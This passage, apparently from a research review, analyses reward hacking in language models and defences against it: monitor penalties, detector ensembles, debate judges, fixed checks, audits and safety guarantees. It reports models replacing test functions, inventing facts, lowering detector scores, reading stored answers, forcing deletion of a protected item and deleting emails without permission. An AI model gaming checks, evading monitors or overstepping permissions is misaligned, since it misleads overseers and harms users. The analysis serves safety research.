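An agent can also drift towards harm without training, by revising its work in response to feedback. *LCO* calls this in-context reward hacking. In one test, models repeatedly rewrote a social media post to make it more engaging, and an automatic tool rated each version for toxicity. Toxicity tended to rise in 55% of sequences for GPT-3.5, 69% for Qwen2.5-72B, 76% for GPT-4 and 85% for Llama-3.1-405B. Random changes would produce a rise in about half of the sequences, so 55% is weak evidence of drift and 85% is much stronger.

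In a second test, the same four models carried out tasks with simulated tools, and GPT-4 judged their behavior unsafe in 22% to 33% of the tasks. Repeated attempts don't explain all of the unsafe behavior, because a model can do something unsafe on its first try. Tool failures seemed to make GPT-3.5 less safe. Its unsafe rate rose from 10% with no failures to 32% with up to two, then fell to 8% with up to three, perhaps because the agent gave up. GPT-4's unsafe rate did not rise in this way.

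Neither test penalised harm, so they show how pursuing a goal can increase harm but not how a policy gets past a cost model. They are still relevant to measuring exposure. One agent, asked to delete certain items from a to-do list, found that one was protected and tried to change its status so that the deletion would go through. Developers who sampled only the agent's first action would have seen a harmless search. To estimate how often an agent produces such violations, they would need to run whole episodes, including ones in which its tools fail.

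## Training with penalties from an imperfect detector

In most of those experiments, the judge's verdict was the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) instead used the verdict as a cost in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks with loopholes and penalised it when a detector flagged cheating. Each episode was a single response. There was no budget, and the penalty had a fixed weight, like a constant multiplier λ.

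### Three tasks with loopholes

In the coding task, a response earned 3 points if the program passed its tests and 0.5 if it compiled, but the program could replace the function that ran the tests. In the medical task, an answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician, or 0.5 for being wrong but agreeing with the patient's suggestion. The biography task rewarded accuracy, quality and the number of facts, and gave the number double weight, so the model could raise its reward by inventing facts.

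The model exploited all three loopholes without seeding. Wong and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 256 responses per step and ran every version with ten random seeds. They counted a coding run as a failure if responses that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct responses fell below half its starting level.

The detector was either an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations and was trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. In the coding task, a flag subtracted 3 points, as many as passing the tests added. Most runs failed anyway, and policies learned to lower the detector's score. The model solved slightly more problems after training against the judge than before training, and slightly fewer after training against the probe.

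### Random errors and real ones

To find out how much the pattern of errors matters, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by flipping a random share of the true labels. Simulated detectors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did as well as or better than the real judge and probe, both at suppressing cheating and at improving the model's coding. Before training, the judge was 86% accurate and the probe 76%.

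The paper explains the result at 90% with a sum. A response that cheats earns 3.5 points and incurs the penalty 90% of the time, so cheating is worth

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

Around the time cheating takes off, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. If the detector wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, trying is worth

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

(The paper describes the false alarms as falling on 10% of correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires them to fall on 10% of all honest attempts.) The same sum for the other detectors, using error rates from before training, gives

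| Detector | False alarms (α) | Missed cheating (β) | Value of cheating | Value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 30% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| LLM judge | 3.5% | 33% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 10% | 49% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

By this calculation, the judge should have worked far better than the 70% detector, because it left cheating and trying almost level, but it did no better. The calculation therefore can't explain the 70% detector's result, at least when it uses error rates from the start of training. A likely reason is that the judge's error rates changed during training. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues checked for this, its accuracy fell by 43%, whereas a detector with random errors stays 70% accurate whatever the policy does.

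The comparison does not separate the effect of the error pattern from the effect of penalty frequency. The 70% detector penalised 30% of honest responses and the judge only 3.5%, and more frequent penalties helped on their own. A simulated detector with the judge's error rates, 3.5% and 33%, would isolate the effect of the error pattern.

Before training, GLM 5.1 was no more accurate a judge than Qwen3 235B (85.2% against 85.7%), but its accuracy held up better during training. The model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against Qwen3 235B.

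### When honest work pays

The sum has a general form. Let w be the penalty as a multiple of the 3-point reward, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. Trying is worth more than cheating when

w(1 − α − β) > 1 − s

Random errors shrink the measured cost of a violation by the same factor as the one in the bracket. With w = 1 and s = 0.35, α + β must stay below 35%. If the detector starts missing 80% of cheating while α stays at 3.5%, w has to rise to 3.9.

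An adjustable multiplier could move in the wrong direction here, because a rising β lowers the measured cost, as in the earlier example of the hedging agent.

### Stronger and more frequent penalties

Wong and colleagues tried penalties weighted at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing the tests, and changed the detector's threshold so that it flagged more or fewer responses. They also compared a fixed penalty for each flag with one proportional to the detector's score, and with removing flagged responses from training.

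Light penalties and high thresholds did not reduce cheating. The more the penalties mattered relative to the rest of the reward early in training, the fewer runs failed (a correlation of −0.65). But stronger penalties also gave policies more incentive to adapt to the detector. At the heaviest setting, a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs failed differently, by collapsing into worthless answers. The average penalty in those runs was nearly as large as the whole reward for a correct program, so the policy learned mainly from the detector.

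False alarms help to explain this. If a detector flags 30% of honest responses and the fixed penalty has double weight, an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.25 on average, which is less than the zero earned by an unflagged answer that gets no reward.

A detector can deteriorate during training without any cheating to reveal it. One run used a probe with a low threshold, which at first flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms. By the end, the probe flagged almost none and the policy had not cheated, so the log looked excellent. But the share of cheating that the probe caught in a fixed set of known examples had dropped from 89% to 48%. A developer who measured β only before training would have had no reason to suspect this drop.

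Discarding flagged responses puts less pressure on the policy to adapt, but the policy learns less from it. Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to decide what to discard, four of ten runs ended in cheating. The labels counted a response as cheating only if it successfully replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. Responses that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in the training data and reinforced replacing the tests. The email agent would have the same problem if its cost counted only deletions that the user regretted, because training would still reinforce deleting without permission whenever the user did not mind.

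### Easier problems

Whether an honest attempt is worth more than cheating depends as much on s, the rate at which honest attempts succeed, as on the detector. With the 90% detector, both are worth 0.8 when s is 20%. When s is 49%, an honest attempt is worth 1.67.

Those were the starting success rates on the hardest and easiest of three equally sized problem sets. Without any detector, every run on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easy set, and the final models scored about 4 points higher on the test problems. Doubling the length of training on the easy set changed almost nothing, so the easier problems did more than delay the cheating.

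One would not predict this from the sum alone, since cheating always earns more reward when there is no penalty. Easier problems change how much a successful exploit stands out within its GRPO group, as in the earlier mathematics and programming experiments. The drawback of using easier problems is that developers usually train on hard ones to teach the model what it can't yet do. A safety team would also need easy tasks that the agent can often complete within the user's limits.

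### Redesigned detectors

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and switched to a stronger judge. With the probe, they discarded flagged responses instead of penalising them. The table gives the percentage-point change in the cheating rate compared with training without a detector.

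| Task | Detector | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical | LLM judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biography | LLM judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both improved designs reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. This is the best evidence that a penalty from a learned detector can work, although the researchers knew which loophole they were trying to close.

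Lowering the threshold barely changed the medical probe's overall accuracy, which went from 62% to 61%. On test data, the share of cheating it caught rose from 18% to 75%, and the share of honest answers it flagged rose from 10% to 48%. A detector with that many false positives can be useful for deciding which responses to leave out of training. It would not work as a cost model for a budget without a correction, because an agent that took 50 harmless steps would have a measured cost of about 24.

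The success with biographies is also narrower than the 86 points suggest. Wong and colleagues counted a biography as cheating if Wikipedia supported less than 20% of its claims and its score for detail was above 0.7. Training without a detector lowered the share of supported claims from 23% to 11%. Training with the improved judge raised it to 32%, but a model trained without the loophole reached 49%.

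The probe failed on biographies because the cheating changed. It detected 68% of the cheating examples in its own data but only about 30% of those the policy produced once it began cheating.

These results all come from one small model that answered without a visible chain of reasoning. A more capable agent might adapt faster or differently, and a real deployment has loopholes that nobody has labelled.

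### Several detectors at once

One precaution is to train against several detectors. Averaging their scores dilutes any one detector's mistakes. Worst-case scoring is more cautious and uses the highest cost that any detector assigns. As with juries of safety judges, using several detectors helps less when they make the same mistakes.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and an independent part. Averaging the judges' scores shrinks only the independent part. With a shared variance of 0.4 and an individual variance of 0.6, the average of five judges has an error variance of 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52.

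Disagreement among the judges is a poor warning sign because it reflects only the individual part of their errors. It averages 0.48 in this example. If the shared variance were 0.9 and the individual variance 0.1, disagreement would fall to 0.08 and the panel would look more trustworthy, even though its error variance would rise to 0.92.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can never reveal the error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge scores courteous deletions one point too low. The scores would be the same if courtesy really made a deletion one point less harmful, so comparing the judges can't settle which is true. That requires a label from outside the panel. If the label comes from one stronger judge, random errors in its scores will look like an error that the whole panel shares.

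Real judges seem to share the weaknesses that policies learn to exploit. When the policies in the coding task lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 235B by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses. A panel of those four judges would therefore have deteriorated too. The intervals are wide, however, and Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might not share these weaknesses.

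*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found no significant gain from averaging several reward models over using the latest one alone. Worst-case scoring did better when the reward models were larger. Both methods require every model to score every response during training. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that need less computation, in which the models share most of their network or developers average their parameters into one model. Models that share most of their network probably also have more errors in common.

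Worst-case scoring of a cost also increases false alarms. If three detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 2% and a missed-violation rate of 30%, and their errors are independent, flagging a step when any detector flags it cuts the missed-violation rate to 2.7% but raises the false-alarm rate to 5.9%. Over 50 harmless steps, that is an average of 2.9 false alarms instead of 1. If the detectors all miss the same violations, the missed-violation rate stays at 30% and only the false alarms increase.

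### Retraining on the policy's current outputs

A cost model goes out of date as the policy changes, so developers can collect the policy's latest outputs, have people label them and retrain the cost model. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this process with a reward model. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model provided the labels in place of people, so they could compare the learned reward with the "true" one.

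Retraining helped a good deal, with most of the gain coming in the first three rounds. In the first round, the true reward fell sharply and became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance, but some exploitation remained whatever the researchers did.

The best results came from keeping all the old labels and restarting the policy from its original version in each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from what they had already learned. Developers therefore have to collect new labels each round, train the reward model on a growing set of labels, and discard the previous round's policy training.

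Wong and colleagues similarly trained a probe on cheating from three earlier coding runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, none ended in cheating. The probe also suppressed cheating in runs with new seeds, but its scores in those runs drifted down about as much as the original probe's had. Repeating each run from the start with a purpose-built detector is too expensive for large models.

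Updating the penalty during a single run takes less compute. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses every five steps, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge model then checks every response and deducts 0.5 points for each penalty that applies.

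Models were trained on counselling replies and short stories and evaluated on external benchmarks. Near the end of training, the counselling model scored 3.84 with the evolving penalties, compared with 3.39 with the reward model alone. The writing model scored 60.8 with the penalties and 56.0 without them. Retraining the reward model on the discovered bad habits instead let exploitation return and gave worse results than the evolving penalties.

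This defence can only respond to habits that have already appeared. In the counselling runs, the share of replies that began with "Okay" kept climbing until a penalty explicitly targeted that habit. A rare habit could go unnoticed for some time, because a new penalty needs examples from the responses to at least two different prompts. If 1% of responses contain a violation, about one check in 25 will include two such responses, so the average wait is around 125 steps. That delay is tolerable if the violation is a repeated phrase, but less so if an agent is deleting people's files.

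There is little evidence from agents at a larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that developers audited agents' trajectories throughout training, repaired the loopholes they found, and set the reward of confirmed exploits to zero. The share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2%, but this figure excludes any that the audits missed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on exploitation that is harder to see.

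### Limits on drift

Most training methods already penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, usually measuring the change by KL divergence. Wong and colleagues used such a penalty in every run, but the model still cheated.

The arithmetic suggests why. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from 1% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.8 nats

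Divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The weight on drift in those runs was 0.001. If the penalty were subtracted directly from the reward, it would reduce the reward by 0.004 points, while a successful exploit earns 3. This comparison is rough because the algorithm applies the penalty separately from the reward, but the gap is large.

The weight would have to be nearly 800 times larger to cancel a gain of 3 points, and it would then penalize a good habit that started out equally rare just as much. *PIRA* (2025) argues more generally that limits on drift often leave much of a model's potential unused.

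A limit is more useful when developers know roughly where training goes wrong. In Wolf and colleagues' first round of experiments, the collapse came beyond about 200 nats, so stopping earlier would have avoided it. They could identify that point only by comparing with the true reward. The limit on χ² divergence discussed earlier has a firmer basis, since it bounds how far selection can raise the share of missed violations, but it too restricts both good and bad changes.

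### Judges that hear a debate

A judge may catch more flaws if someone points out what to look for. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as the judge. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic and argued against each solution. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r.

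Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. The peaks themselves were close:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost to the judge's errors. The figures come from three runs without debate, four with it and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference, because the calculations treat several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate's lasting accuracy matters more than its two-point gain, since a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

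Debate is slower to train, partly because half of each batch goes to the critic. It also adds a second player that can exploit the judge. In early experiments the critic won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its contributions to between 50 and 150 words, which also limited how well it could explain a subtle mistake. Other attempts to help the judge failed. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation than asking it to judge a single solution, a result relevant to methods that train agents on pairwise comparisons.

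Nobody has tested debate on a safety cost. The critic would be rewarded for persuading the judge that a violation had occurred, so it might raise false alarms as well as catch more violations. In the mathematics runs, the critic rarely conceded late in training, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, although the judge's overall ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not decline. Whether someone approved a deletion is also less clear-cut than whether a mathematical answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate did better than three other forms of oversight, but all four became less successful as the system under oversight grew stronger.

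### Checks that no model can overrule

Fixed rules avoid the problem of persuasion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems that improve their own prompts for reviewing contracts and code. These systems change the prompts but not the model's weights, so the evidence is about search against a judge, not reinforcement learning.

One of Wahi's systems repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's scores for code quality closer to a set of reference scores. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 12 of the 15 code directories used for tuning (80%) and on 28 of the 54 in the full suite (51.9%). It therefore agreed with them on 16 of the 39 directories outside the tuning set (41%).

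Overfitting explains only part of the drop. Senior engineers scored the 15 tuning directories, but a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the disagreement may be that model's error. The sample is too small to measure the gap precisely, but a developer who saw only the 80% figure would have trusted the judge far too much.

Four rounds of rewording the judge's instructions did not improve its agreement on the full suite. The only change that helped was making the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

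Wahi's remedy is to let fixed checks overrule the model that reviews proposed changes. A program rejects any change that makes too many edits, contains instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The system then reruns the tests and reverses changes that lower the pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of these changes before the system reversed them, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

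Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from a faulty test case. Agents had scored 100% on a suite that included it because they had found the stored answers. Without access to them, the same agent scored 68.1%.

Rules take little compute to run, and a policy can't get past them with persuasive text. However, they catch only what someone thought to write down, which Wahi lists as a limitation. For the email agent, a program could refuse any call to the delete function unless the user had pressed a button to approve it. That would have protected Yue's inbox, where the agent deleted messages directly. It would not stop the agent from creating a mail rule that deletes messages overnight, unless whoever wrote the check had also thought of mail rules.

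## What formal guarantees cover when the cost is learned

Unlike a written rule, a theorem can cover every policy that a training method might produce, but only for the cost it specifies. When that cost is learned, the theorem usually bounds the cost model's estimate rather than the true cost.

The gap between true and measured cost is the cost model's average error on what the policy does, so

true cost ≤ measured cost + bound on the cost model's error under the final policy

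Suppose the email agent has a budget of 0.1 unauthorised deletions per episode and a measured cost of 0.06. If the cost model could be missing up to 0.05 per episode, the true cost could be as high as 0.11, so the measurement doesn't establish that the agent meets its budget.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is unusual in including an explicit error term. It assumes that the error in each step's predicted cost stays below σ during deployment, and requires σ times the number of steps to be smaller than a safety margin. With 50 steps and a margin of 0.05, σ must be below 0.001. The paper justifies this assumption by supposing the model is expressive enough to predict costs accurately. That is a weak basis for a language agent, because an expressive cost model can still be wrong about behaviour missing from its training data.

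### Noisy, biased and changing costs

Liu and colleagues assume that the error term is zero on average. Their first algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to the estimated cost of each action and runs only policies whose total cost, including these margins, is within the budget. Until the margins are small enough, it repeats a policy already known to be safe.

The margins don't correct bias. If a judge underestimates each step's cost by an average of 0.01, the algorithm will eventually accept policies that exceed the budget by 0.5 over a 50-step episode.

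The margins also depend on the number of possible situations (states). The algorithm multiplies its basic uncertainty by 1 + (states × steps), which is 50,001 for 1,000 states and 50 steps. A language agent has far more than 1,000 states.

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) allows the costs to change from one episode to the next, even if an adversary chooses the changes. The total change, called corruption and written C, is the sum over all episodes of the distances between each episode's average costs and a fixed table of costs, using the table that makes this sum smallest. If the rewards change more than the costs do, C measures the change in rewards instead. Over T episodes, the total excess over the budget grows roughly as √T + C, and episodes under budget do not offset those over it.

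Ignoring constants, the √T term is 100 for 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode, and this average shrinks as training continues. If the costs differ from the fixed table by 0.05 in every episode, C is 500, which adds 0.05 per episode however long training lasts. An older impossibility result shows that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss in the worst case.

C measures how much a judge's costs change during training, so a judge that always scores courteous deletions as harmless has zero corruption even though it is wrong. The theorem also measures the excess with the changing costs. If a judge becomes more lenient during training, the theorem limits the excess by the lenient standard. A limit on the true excess would have to include the judge's total distance from the true cost, which is the unknown error term again.

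*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that does not use a learned cost model. Several people judge whether each response is safe, and the algorithm converts the share of "safe" votes into a distance from the limit. People also compare responses from the current policy with responses from slightly altered versions of it, which shows the direction in which to change the policy. The algorithm then takes steps small enough that, with high probability, every policy it runs, including the altered versions, stays within the limits.

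This needs a starting policy known to be safe, a limit on how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters, and a known formula linking people's votes to the true cost. If people overlook a certain kind of harm, the formula is wrong and the guarantee fails. The method also needs an enormous number of votes. For a policy with n parameters and an error tolerance of ε, the number grows roughly as

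1/ε⁸ + n⁵/ε⁷

With ε = 0.1 and only 1,000 parameters, the second term is 10²², ignoring constants. In small experiments, the method stayed within its limits throughout training, while a method with an adjustable multiplier repeatedly exceeded them but came closer to the best possible reward.

### A held-out safety test

HC-RLHF, short for high-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback, adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, proceed as follows:

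1. They divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. They train a candidate policy under a stricter constraint than the real one, to improve its chance of passing the test.
3. The candidate answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. They calculate an upper limit on the average cost: the sample average plus t × (standard deviation)/√m, where m is the number of answers and t depends on the chosen confidence.
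5. If the upper limit is within the budget, they release the candidate. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. The chat model described earlier has an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70, so its upper limit would be −0.58 + 1.28 × 16.70/√4,000 ≈ −0.24. Because the test covers only the average cost, the model would pass with a budget of 0 even though nearly half of its answers may be on the unsafe side of zero.

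Under the theorem, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance (or whatever level the developers choose) of returning a policy that is over budget. The theorem assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that the prompts in deployment resemble those in the test. It also covers only one test of one candidate. If developers submitted ten candidates that were exactly at the budget, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed.

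This test applies to the policy that the developers release, unlike a theorem about training. But the paper defines "unsafe" as an average score above the budget on its own learned cost model. It uses the same model to compute the training penalty, to score the safety test and to check afterwards whether the test was right. In 30 trials, no released policy was over budget on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence, so the result supports the 10% guarantee but provides no evidence about harm that the cost model misses.

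The budget of 0 is also arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe/unsafe terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. There is some independent evidence of improvement, since GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. But comparing two models can't show whether either one meets a budget.

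### The constant in the fixed-penalty theorem

Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the budget. Training maximises

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

Their theorem says that the best policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. The reasoning is short. Compare that best policy with any policy that meets the budget and so pays no penalty. The best policy scores at least as high, which means

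reward of best policy − λ × excess ≥ reward of safe policy

and therefore

excess ≤ (reward of best policy − reward of safe policy) / λ

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the difference is at most R_max and the published constant is correct. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the difference can be 2R_max, so λ must be at least 2R_max/ε. The published proof implicitly assumes that the safe policy's average reward is not negative.

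A small example shows why the factor of two matters. Let R_max be 1, ε be 0.1 and the budget be 0. Suppose one answer has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.15. With the published λ of 10, the second answer scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, which is higher than the first answer's −1, so the best policy exceeds the budget by 0.15. With λ = 20, the second answer scores −2, so the best policy chooses the first. Negative rewards are normal for a reward model trained on comparisons, because the zero point of its scale is arbitrary.

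This is easy to repair, and the corrected theorem is sound but weak at the penalties used in practice. Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment, and one of their settings was 30. If rewards ranged from −5 to 5, the theorem would limit the excess to 10/30, or about 0.33, on a cost scale from 0 to 1. The theorem also requires the exact best policy, which training a large network is not guaranteed to find.

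More importantly, the theorem uses the learned cost. A larger λ would do little about the 56 unsafe answers that the cost model passed in the expert check described earlier, because the penalty depends on the cost model's scores.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the penalty weight λ instead of choosing it by experiment. For their objective, which also penalises drift from the original model, a larger λ never raises the expected measured cost. They can therefore use samples from the original model to search for the λ that meets the budget. Their method also takes the cost model as given, and they warn that the result may be sensitive to a change in the prompts.

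### Limits on the whole distribution

An average cost can hide a few very harmful responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the new policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. Its method, RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest and adds up the improvements at each position. The new policy must improve by at least a set amount, κ. Developers can give more weight to the most costly responses, for example by counting only the worst 5%.

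The constraint counts improvements over the reference policy but does not subtract the cases where the new policy is worse. Suppose every response from the reference policy costs 0 and κ is 1. A new policy whose responses cost −2 in 60% of cases and 4 in the other 40% has an improvement of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it satisfies the constraint, but its average cost rises to 0.4. The paper's guarantee of lower risk applies in full only if the new policy is nowhere worse than the reference. The paper reports that such reversals typically disappear as training converges, and all seven versions of RAD had a lower average measured cost than the reference.

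One advantage of comparing two policies, rather than using a fixed threshold as HC-RLHF does, is that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. But the scores still come from a learned model. If the model misses a violation, it gives that response a low cost. The response may then appear to be among the safest, so putting extra weight on the worst-scoring 5% doesn't help catch it.

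The cost model classified 88% to 97% of responses as safe under the different versions of RAD, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini separately judged responses to HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. It rated the RAD version that counted only the highest-cost responses better than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of requests and worse on 24.9%. That advantage is smaller than the variation between the three training runs.

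### Calibration and a changing policy

Conformal methods turn a set of labelled examples into a guarantee about the next example without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose people label the harm in 99 trajectories from one policy and sort them from least to most harmful. A 100th trajectory from the same policy is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the chance that it is more harmful than the 95th of the original 99 is at most 5%.

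That argument requires all 100 trajectories to come from the same policy. If training continues after calibration, the next trajectory comes from a different policy and may be much more likely to land near the top. Choosing the finished policy with the lowest estimate is also a problem, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) states that using conformal results to select a policy "nullifies coverage guarantees".

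The solution starts with a policy already known to be safe and limits how far a new policy can depart from it. If no response is more than four times as likely under the new policy as under the safe one, the new policy's violation rate is at most four times as high. For example, if the safe policy's rate is 0.5%, the new policy's rate is at most 2%. The actual method is less cautious than this bound. It reweights the harms observed under the safe policy to estimate the new policy's harm, tries limits from strict to loose, and stops before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance.

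Of these results, this one comes closest to bounding true cost, because it uses losses that the agent observes directly. The guarantee would cover harm as people judge it if people labelled the harms, but only measured cost if an LLM judge did. The method also assumes that the environment doesn't change. A limit on departures from earlier behaviour becomes strict over long episodes, because if each of 50 actions can be up to 1.1 times as likely as before, a whole trajectory can be 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as likely. The experiments covered medical questions, active learning and biological sequence design, not agents with tools.

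Another approach is to widen the threshold after every update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) does this for control systems, assuming a bound on how much a policy change can alter a trajectory's score. For a language agent, that bound could be as large as the whole range of scores, since changing one early word can lead to a different tool call.

It is simpler to calibrate again once training has finished. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, do so for a system that decides when to rely on a cheap language model and when to use an expensive one. Their guarantee during training requires the policy to settle down, so they recalibrate the final version on held-out questions with known answers. (The "cost" in their title is the fee for using the models, not harm.)

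The results differ in how they treat the cost model's error:

| Result | Cost it limits | Policies it covers | Cost model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Observed cost with random noise | Every policy run in training | Assumed to average zero |
| Stradi and colleagues | Changing observed costs | All training episodes together | Not bounded |
| Chen and colleagues | Cost inferred from human votes | Every policy run in training | No cost model, but assumes a known link between votes and harm |
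| Chittepu and colleagues (HC-RLHF) | Learned cost | The tested policy | Not bounded |
| Pandit and colleagues | Learned cost | The exact best policy | Not bounded |
| Chittepu and colleagues (RAD) | Learned cost, relative to a reference | Policies nowhere worse than the reference | Not bounded |
| Prinster and colleagues | Observed loss | Policies close to a safe one | Bounded if the losses are true harms |

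Two results from earlier sections also concern the error term. RLSF proves that, given perfect labels and complete data, the inferred cost is never too low, so the error is harmless. The limit on χ² divergence restricts how much the error can grow when selection favours certain answers, but using it still requires measuring the error before selection.

### Auditing the final policy

Developers can also estimate the error directly. They freeze the policy, sample trajectories at random and have trusted reviewers label them. This requires no assumptions about how the policy or the cost model was trained, so it works even if the policy has learned to exploit the cost model.

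If reviewers find no violations in 300 random trajectories, developers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trajectories without a violation.

An audit can also correct the cost model's figures. Suppose the cost model flags 2.0% of 10,000 trajectories. In a separate random sample of 500, reviewers find 12 violations that the model missed and 4 false alarms. The corrected rate is

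2.0% + (12 − 4)/500 = 2.0% + 1.6% = 3.6%

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the audit. Each audited trajectory contributes +1 for a missed violation, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, which gives the correction a standard error of 0.80 percentage points. The flag rate has a standard error of only 0.14 points. Together they give a 95% interval of roughly 2.0% to 5.2%.

Without the audit, the interval would be narrow, 1.7% to 2.3%, and would exclude the corrected estimate. In tests reported in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased, while corrected intervals contained it about as often as intended.

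The 10,000 automated verdicts add little here because the cost model misses most violations. Suppose it flagged 10 of the 500 audited trajectories, the same 2.0%, and six of those flags were correct. Reviewers then found 18 violations in all, of which the model caught a third. The audit alone gives 18/500 = 3.6%, with almost the same interval. PPI++, a method which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes and tests, reduces the weight on the automated verdicts when they are unreliable. In this example the best weight is about 0.55, and the interval narrows slightly, to 2.1%–5.1%.

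Alternatively, developers can estimate the false-alarm and missed-violation rates from labelled examples and reverse their effect, as in the correction for random errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this remains valid when the share of violations changes, as long as the two error rates stay the same. The method is attractive because developers could then reuse old labels.

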